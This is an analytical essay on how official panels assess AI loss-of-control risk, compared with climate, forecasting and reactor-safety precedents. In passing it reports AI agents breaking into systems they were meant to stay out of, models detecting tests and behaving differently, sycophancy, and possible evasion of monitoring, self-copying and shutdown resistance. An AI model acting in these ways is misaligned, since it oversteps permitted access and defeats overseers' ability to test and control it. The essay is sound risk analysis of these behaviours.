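The most detailed criticism is that the panel writes about AI as though nobody had made it. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, July 2026) compares the preliminary report's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or the people who set them. Salvaggio also objects to the panel writing that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", even though companies trained them in a way that rewarded flattery and then released them.

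Salvaggio has a point about the wording, especially on loss of control, where the panel hardly mentions developers. But he overstates it when he writes that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report. The panel writes that AI's persuasive power is "engineered, not inevitable", that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release, and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. He is also wrong to say that the panel leans on benchmark scores without acknowledging their limits. It explains that models may have memorised the answers, that many tests have become too easy, and that some models can detect when they are being tested.

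Salvaggio considers the IPCC a better example because it reminds people year after year that human activity causes global warming. The comparison supports his argument less than he wants, because the IPCC had to establish that people were the cause, whereas nobody disputes that people make AI systems. Even then, the IPCC named no oil company. Using more active verbs won't settle the hard question about AI, which is whether the makers can foresee and prevent what their systems do.

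In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a similar case against the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They criticized the brief's choice of incident, its humanlike language and its treatment of company liability, as well as the panel's opacity.

On the choice of incident, Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel presented an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight as a new kind of danger peculiar to AI agents. They say the system did not fail, because a company that gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules will get harmful shortcuts. The panel had in fact put the security failure first, as its default interpretation. The mechanism that Tucker and colleagues describe is also close to what safety researchers mean by misalignment, in which training and instructions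 produce behaviour the developer did not want. The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what to call it and whom to hold responsible, although an inquiry can find both a technical fault in the system and negligence by the company running it.

They have a stronger point when they ask what one case can prove. The panel picked this incident because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. Bengio replies that misaligned goals have been observed elsewhere too, but those observations include many of the staged experiments that this incident was supposed to improve on as evidence.

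The complaint about language is partly right. The brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "goal", "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. It also attributes that behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", which hardly supports the charge that the panel shields companies. But the panel does not always limit itself to describing observable behaviour. In one passage quoted by Tucker and colleagues, agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group, where "willingly" describes a motive that nobody observed.

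Tucker and colleagues go further and argue that what an agent writes while working, including messages to other agents, reflects only which outputs are plausible given its training and the input. If they are right, readers should not infer intentions from it. Researchers still disagree about how much such text shows about what drives a model's behaviour. Whatever their notes meant, the agents entered systems they were meant to stay out of. The claim that they knowingly broke the rules depends much more on how the notes are interpreted. The panel should have distinguished the two claims, since the second is the one that makes the incident look like a warning about future systems.

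On liability, Tucker and colleagues argue that corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without any appeal to a "scientifically contested catastrophic-risk narrative". This is sensible advice to governments, because a minister who dismisses warnings of human extinction can still want companies to pay for breaking into someone else's computers. The panel does discuss liability, but it could not have recommended it because its mandate forbids prescriptions. It calls civil liability an established way to place some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible, lists difficulties with proving causation and defining reasonable care, and considers how insurers might encourage caution. It also treats safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

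Another difficulty the panel lists is that some losses are too large for a single firm to cover. A company can compensate Hugging Face, but if the worst fears about AI came true, no company would be able to pay, and there might be nobody left to sue. Liability may still reduce that risk by making firms more careful in general, but a government cannot judge whether that is enough without some idea of how large the losses might be, which is contested.

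Their accusation that the panel is opaque deserves more attention than the other three. The panel lists its members by name and promises to keep successive versions of the brief online. But the preliminary report doesn't attach names to its chapters, and its disclaimer allows for disagreement without recording any. If Barral or anyone else objected to the passages on loss of control, readers can't tell from the text. Because the panel asks the world to trust its consensus on a subject this divided, it should at least publish reviewers' comments and its replies, as the IPCC does.

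### Whether two reports are two pieces of evidence

Ministers now have warnings about control of AI from two official bodies, and Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf also links the two. He is a German member of the UN Panel and is among the experts named in the second Key Update, which Bengio issued in November 2025.

How much a second warning should count depends on whether the second panel could have reached a different conclusion. As an illustration, a panel might be three times as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. Warnings from two such panels working independently should raise the estimated odds of danger ninefold. If the second panel would have repeated the first regardless of the truth, the two warnings together should raise the odds only threefold.

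The preliminary report is closer to the second case. The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for its account of alignment risks, for the evidence dilemma and for the point that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. It lists that report twice in its references. The two bodies also divided the field between them, since Bengio's other team narrowed its scope in 2026 to complement the UN's work. Some of this dependence would remain under different leaders, because any two panels that review the same few hundred papers will tend to reach the same conclusions. A different co-chair would have removed only the part that comes from one man's judgement, though that part may be large on a disputed subject.

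The panel's other members accepted the second report, at least in broad terms, and it puts loss of control among the main risks of AI. Most of them had no role in Bengio's earlier work, and they come from countries as far apart politically as China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. Their acceptance is evidence that the concern extends beyond one circle of researchers, which gives it more standing. It is much weaker evidence that the concern is correct, because few of the 40 are likely to have examined the evidence on loss of control themselves, and a member who cared mainly about languages or children's rights had little reason to contest a paragraph on AI agents.

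The September brief is a better candidate for a second piece of evidence, because the incident took place after the research cut-off for Bengio's other report and METR investigated it separately. If this evidence should change anyone's mind, that is mainly because of what the agents did and what METR found, and only slightly because a UN panel repeated it. The next International AI Safety Report will almost certainly discuss the same incident, and readers will need to avoid counting it twice.

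The overlap is also a risk for people who share Bengio's worries, because anyone who thinks he exaggerates can now dismiss both bodies with one argument. The UN Panel could make that harder by letting members who doubt the danger explain why, under their own names, next to the passages they dispute.

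## Assessing risks from AI systems that do not yet exist

Nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, and the systems that might do so do not exist yet. A scientific panel may still have something to assess. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, was also about the future, and it was written before scientists could show that people had warmed the planet at all. But it drew on other evidence, most of which has no counterpart in AI research.

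### What climate scientists had in 1990

The IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary* sorted its conclusions by how the panel had reached them. It listed as "certain" that greenhouse gases keep the Earth warm and that emissions would add to the warming. It used "calculate with confidence" for the finding that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require an immediate cut of more than 60% in emissions. It used "predict" for model results, which showed warming of about 0.3°C per decade, within a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C, if emissions continued as usual. It put past warming under "judgement". The planet was 0.3°C to 0.6°C warmer than a century earlier, but this could have been largely natural, and the panel did not expect to be able to tell for a decade or more.

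The climate panel was more certain about the future than about the past because it had measured the cause and understood how it worked. Carbon dioxide had risen from 280 parts per million before the industrial revolution to 353. Air trapped in Antarctic ice showed that carbon dioxide and methane had risen and fallen closely with local temperature for 160,000 years.

The 1990 report also relied on a good deal of judgement. The models then available estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.9°C and 5.2°C of warming, with most close to 4°C. The newer models gave lower values, so the report gave a best estimate of 2.5°C and a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The IPCC acknowledged in 2007 that the report had not defined how likely the true value was to fall in that range.

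*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened. A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To test the physics, the paper divided both projected and observed warming by the change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed temperature changes, and 14 were consistent with observed warming per unit of forcing. The IPCC's 1990 projection was consistent with both.

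Some of the early climate modellers were partly lucky. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which exaggerated the warming, and left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which reduced it. The IPCC did not have this record of the models' accuracy in 1990, since most of it had yet to happen. But it did have a way to separate the physics from guesses about human behaviour, which is why Hausfather and colleagues describe projections as predictions that hold only under a given set of emissions.

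### What AI researchers have

The trend in capabilities is the closest AI equivalent to the carbon dioxide curve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that puts the doubling time for certain software tasks at four to seven months. These measurements are real and important, but nobody has a formula for converting task length into danger the way climate scientists can convert carbon dioxide into degrees of warming.

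Laboratory experiments show how an AI system can come to pursue the wrong goal. Bengio et al. (2026) describe one in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers any better. Other researchers can repeat such experiments, which is a strength, but an agent that misses a coin is very different from a system that fights its operators. AI models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem climate scientists do not face when they measure the atmosphere.

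Incidents outside the laboratory, such as the one at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026, avoid some of these problems, but there are few of them and people tend to notice the striking ones. The theoretical argument is much older. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both worried about machines escaping control, and instrumental convergence gives a reason why they might. But unlike climate theory, which makes numerical predictions that observations could have contradicted, the theory of misaligned AI mostly predicts a tendency, not how strong it is or when it will appear.

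AI researchers do not agree on what they are trying to predict. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offered enough support for a common, clear definition of loss of control. By then, California and the EU had already written the term into their rules for AI companies. Two experts who give different probabilities for loss of control may therefore be thinking of different events.

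Assessing the risks of future AI systems depends much more on expert judgement than the IPCC's 1990 climate assessment did. The IPCC used judgement to choose a number within a range that models had produced, whereas an AI expert who estimates the chance of catastrophe has to use judgement to set the range as well.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments may have to decide what to do about AI before any of this improves. In describing the evidence dilemma, the UN Panel warns only that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to use it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, also warns that governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm.

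One argument for acting early is that AI companies hold evidence outsiders lack. They have more capable systems in-house than the public can use, and they know what went wrong in training, so outsiders who wait for proof depend on the companies to publish it. Preparation also takes time. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if the risk is substantial, resolving it will require a lot of advance work on technical safety and on governments' ability to evaluate AI.

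*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls for "evidence-based" policy helped to protect the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985, and that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay. It is weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because the paper selects two cases where the danger turned out to be real, and someone could compile a similar list of false alarms.

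People who prefer to wait can point to the harm that acting on a wrong prediction could do. Narayanan and Kapoor, the two sceptics on Bengio's team, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, whose main harms would be familiar ones such as inequality. They still want governments to act, by making it a leading policy goal to reduce uncertainty and by building resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shocks.

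This is surprisingly close to the proposal of Casper and colleagues, who set out 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying AI risks. They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States all had substantial room to do more. Paying for evidence first is the obvious response to the dilemma, and both camps can support it. It doesn't fully resolve the dilemma, though, because the most informative evidence about very capable systems may come only from building them.

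In 1990 the IPCC could say that the longer emissions kept rising, the deeper the later cuts would have to be. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the effects of delay for AI. A minister has to weigh the unknown harm of acting too late against the unknown harm of acting too soon, and the balance probably differs from one measure to another. A duty to report serious incidents is inexpensive and easy to repeal, so it needs much less evidence than a ban on training larger models.

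### Rating a catastrophe link by link

Several things have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe through loss of control, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others. Three are the conditions for loss of control that Bengio's team set out in 2026, and a fourth is that people fail to stop the system. A panel can assess the evidence for each one separately instead of declaring the whole subject uncertain.

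The table rates each link on the IPCC's scales for evidence and agreement. The ratings are illustrative, since no panel has issued them, and a team of specialists might well choose others.

| Link | Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems will become able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist shutdown | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Misaligned goals | Some of these systems will have goals that lead them to undermine human control | Medium | Low | Low |
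| Opportunity | People will give such systems access to important infrastructure or large amounts of computing power | Medium | High | High |
| Failure to stop it | People will not detect and contain the system before it does catastrophic damage | Limited | Low | None given |
| All four together | AI causes a catastrophe through loss of control | Limited | Low | None given |

Capability rates fairly well because years of measurements consistently support it. Opportunity rates highest because it is mostly a claim about what people will do, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to give agents more access and permissions.

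The rating for misaligned goals depends heavily on how the claim is worded. A panel could state without any qualifier that AI systems sometimes do things their developers did not intend, because this is well established. The claim in the table is stronger. Before the 2026 incident, almost all the evidence for it came from staged tests, and "limited" would have been the fairer word. "Low confidence" here means that the support is poor and experts are divided, not that the claim is probably false.

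The fourth link has the least evidence behind it. People did stop OpenAI's agents, which is mildly reassuring, but those agents were far weaker than the systems in question. Experts disagree about whether monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time or whether systems will be able to recognise the monitoring and work around it, and no experiment on today's models can settle that.

A chain of this kind warrants no more confidence than its weakest link. Its overall probability is the probability of the first link, times the probability of the second if the first holds, and so on. Suppose everyone agreed on 90% for capability, 50% for misaligned goals and 90% for opportunity, which together come to about 40%. The total is then 0.04% if the chance of failing to stop such a system is one in a thousand, and 20% if it is one in two. People could agree about three links and still differ five-hundredfold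 on the probability of the outcome.

Few people have tried to estimate the probabilities in such a chain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which splits the risk into four component probabilities of its own, found no expert estimates of any of them. It also notes that scenarios with the same total probability can have very different effects on growth and welfare, so even agreement on the total would not settle what those effects would be.

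Splitting a risk can mislead too. The links are not independent, since a system clever enough to evade oversight would also be harder to stop. Multiplying four separate guesses without allowing for that gives too low an answer. The chain also describes only one route to loss of control. Bengio's team distinguishes it from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose the ability to take them back. That route doesn't require a misaligned goal, and his 2025 team noted that researchers had studied it very little.

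### The forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare and distant events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether informed people can agree on the total risk. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part: 89 experts on various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked through four stages and had incentives to give reasons that would improve one another's forecasts.

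Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave each other reasons for their forecasts, but this did little to change their estimates. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also varied within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read on the graph of results. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call the tournament the best exercise of its kind and use its results as evidence against such exercises.

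Perhaps the participants had not engaged with one another's arguments, since AI was only one subject among many. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the two sides read, forecast and argued by text and video. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

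The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

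Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Knowing the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

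The two sides were much closer about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

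The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. Neither starting point is a finding that a panel could look up. The study was small, and its funder, Open Philanthropy, had helped to pick the concerned participants, so these two groups' failure to converge may not mean that others would fail too. Asking the same 22 people again now would be worthwhile, since the sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views.

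Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks were, so the results don't show that the worried side is right about extinction.

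The institute now runs a regular survey, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced as a way to map the full range of views among experts and the public. In the round of May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes, respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median answers:

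| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are more useful than a single total because they show how much the estimate depends on the speed of progress, which people can observe, but they are still medians of opinions. The same experts and the superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion. The median member of the public put the probability at 35%.

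Good respondents are hard to find. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* noted that a meaningful estimate requires knowing both a field such as virology and how AI is developing, and that very few people do. They saw promise in using language models to simulate experts, because the results often match those of real experts. That would make the procedure cheaper, but the simulated estimates would have no more evidence behind them than the experts' own guesses.

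### Why one number misleads

A panel pressed for a simple answer might average its members' estimates. If five members put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 12.2%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root, is about 0.9%. The median, or middle estimate, is 1%. A newspaper could report that experts see a one-in-eight chance of disaster or a chance of less than one in a hundred, depending on which mean it used, and the arithmetic would be correct either way.

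The averages are also sensitive to different people's estimates. In the figures below, the second column replaces the 50% with Yampolskiy's 99%, and the third replaces the 0.01% with one in a billion.

| | Original five | Highest becomes 99% | Lowest becomes one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Geometric mean | 0.87% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |

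One very worried member can nearly double the arithmetic mean of a panel's risk estimates, and one very confident sceptic can cut the geometric mean to a tenth, or to zero by answering zero. The median is largely unaffected by how extreme these answers are, which is a drawback because the argument is about the extremes.

Which average to use depends on why the estimates differ. If one of the five is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is correct for weighing costs and benefits. If all five are rough estimates of the same quantity, with errors that multiply, the geometric mean makes more sense. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate was 1.6%, and he thought the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%, but he preferred to show the whole spread. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, a forum discussion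 of the essay, one participant saw sound reasons to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.0% for the five estimates above, but also saw a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean.

None of these averages is a consensus. No member of the imaginary panel believes 12.2%, and four of the five would reject 1%.

### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such probability estimates altogether. They argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a doubter. One is to count similar events in the past, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Another is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers combine the two for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones nobody has seen. AI has no such theory, so forecasters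 must rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes the danger much more seriously, agrees that there is no standard method for calculating these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record does not show that a forecaster's estimates of small risks are reliable. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and worsens the score very little each time. Telling the two apart by their scores would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk a thousandfold and nobody would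 find out. The institute itself found that short-term accuracy is a poor guide to whose long-term views to believe, which supports their argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This is plausible, but they set aside possible biases in the other direction because they think those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. The tournament's superforecasters, whose estimates they would trust more if they had to choose, showed such a bias when they gave an average probability of just 9.7% to the progress that AI actually made on four tests.

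The political argument is stronger. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "experts feel that it is 10%" does not give them one. This applies most strongly to burdensome measures, such as restricting the open release of AI models.

Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and had earlier helped to run the study of sceptics and concerned participants. She argues that everyone who discusses policy makes claims about the future, and that people interpret words like "negligible" very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast. She also cites Metaculus forecasters, who put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and about 70% by 11 February 2022, while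 commentators were still writing that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February.

The Ukraine example supports her argument less than she suggests, because countries have invaded their neighbours many times and the forecasters learned within weeks whether they were right. Her point about words is better, and an error in her own essay illustrates it. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Nobody could have noticed this inconsistency if she had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead of numbers.

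That suggests a more limited use for probabilities than either side proposes. They can show whether a person's beliefs are consistent and which events would change them, but they are poor grounds for a law. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. It seems just as reasonable to ask that those policies also help if the risk is high.

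### What a panel could publish instead

The simplest alternative is a conditional statement that one event becomes more likely if another happens. The institute's figures for slow and rapid progress take this form, as do the estimates by Saeri and colleagues with and without new precautions. Their experts thought that even with pragmatic measures, five of the 24 risks would still have a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. A government can act on this kind of estimate because it controls whether the measures are adopted.

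Conditional statements need a clear baseline, which climate scientists have and AI researchers may not. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that one can imagine people burning fuel and doing nothing about the climate. But companies work on making AI systems do what people want as a normal part of building a product, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean for AI. Two experts may imagine different things.

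Working with scenarios is easier for experts because they don't have to say which one will come true. A panel could, for example, describe the dangers of each of the OECD's four scenarios for AI progress, as the IPCC did in 1990 with four paths for emissions. But readers then supply the missing probabilities themselves, so whether a minister plans for the worst scenario or the mildest will depend on how optimistic they are.

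A panel could also name warning signs in advance. Each side would say what it would expect to see if it were wrong, so neither could explain it away later. Hickman thinks that identifying these signs is a large part of what forecasting can offer policymakers. The effect on beliefs may be modest. In one illustration by Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic who starts at 1% would rise to about 3.4% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.4% if it did not. But a sign can trigger a policy, such as mandatory outside testing, even if it persuades no one.

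Choosing which signs to watch for is difficult. Bengio's 2026 team found it hard to say what threshold would justify compulsory measures, and warned that capabilities may combine in unforeseen ways. A model that recognises when it is being tested might also hide the signs. Their wording matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey asking when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.

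If experts remain divided, a panel can at least identify what they disagree about. Rosenberg and colleagues traced the disagreement among their participants to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They also found that concerned participants would change their minds mostly over progress in alignment research, while sceptics would do so mostly over lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Research that answered one side's questions would often not persuade the other, so a panel would need to list the evidence that each side wants.

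A panel could add numbers to such a map. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, which runs from naming the worst case to drawing a family of curves. Each curve shows how likely different amounts of harm are, and the spread between the curves shows how unsure the analysts are. For AI, the curves would lie very far apart, and officials should see that spread before anyone averages the curves.

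Experts can also agree on which research is needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, came out of a meeting that Singapore organised that May. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei. They call it a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and they intend it to complement the International AI Safety Report. It sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and making society more resilient. The contributors raised societal resilience to equal rank with the other areas in 2026.

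Agreement on what to research avoids the dispute over probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both want better tests for dangerous capabilities, and rival companies and governments lose little by saying so. Many of the people involved are also behind the two assessment bodies. Bengio sits on the steering committee, and Stephen Clare, one of his lead writers, is a contributor. But the agreement between American and Chinese companies is new information for a minister. It gives the risk some credibility as a research subject, though less than a finding about the danger itself would, because people can agree that a question deserves study while expecting a reassuring answer.

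## How earlier panels judged disasters that had not happened

Official panels estimated the odds of disasters nobody had seen long before anyone asked one about AI. Since the 1970s they have examined reactor meltdowns, the climate after a nuclear war, the safety of particle colliders and the collapse of ice sheets. In all four cases someone had raised the alarm first, so each case can show how the panel affected the warning's credibility as well as whether the panel's science held up.

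### Reactor accidents

American officials commissioned their best-known study of reactor risk largely to replace an older one. In 1957 a government laboratory had estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished update in 1965 put the worst case at perhaps 45,000. Nobody had a believable estimate of how likely such accidents were. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hoped a new study would persuade the public that reactors were safe. In 1972 they recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

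Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failed system and traces the broken parts and human mistakes that could have caused the failure. Engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, so the team could calculate the probability of a meltdown even though no American commercial reactor had had one. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. Adding the frequencies of all such paths gives the total risk.

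The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to its executive summary, with 100 reactors running, the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people was about one in a million per year, roughly the same as for a meteor strike killing that many. The study team, led by Norman Rasmussen, thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

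Critics including the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary in particular. The commission, which had taken over reactor regulation in 1975, appointed a review group with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which exaggerated the risk. It had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. In the example above, if the event that bursts the pipe also disables the cooling, a meltdown happens once in 1,000 years, a hundred times as often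 as when the failures are independent.

Lewis and colleagues were sure only that the error margins were "greatly understated", but they called the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. The electricity industry's research institute, by contrast, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic.

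On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study and said that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. Ten weeks later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

Both sides could cite the accident as evidence. It began with a small loss of coolant, which the operators made worse, and Rasmussen had listed small leaks and human error among the main contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained only months before that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this finding. But American reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total. At Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one within the first 500 is 2.5%. A single accident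 can't settle the question, but it fits better with a higher rate than Rasmussen estimated.

Lewis gave the critics official support for their complaint that the government had claimed to know more than it did, but he never said that reactors were more dangerous than the government claimed. He told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast, that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk. Risk assessment recovered slowly. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a later history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment, and engineers came to use it to find the weak points in a plant instead of proving to the public that the plant was safe.

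### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a paper on how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate after a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They calculated that soot would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and block enough sunlight to cool much of the Earth for months. The cooling would also harm countries that had taken no part in the war.

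Nobody can test nuclear winter directly. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) explains that researchers have to estimate which targets the bombs would hit, how much would burn, how much smoke the fires would make, how high it would rise and how it would spread, and then work out the cooling. An error in an early estimate carries through to the cooling estimate.

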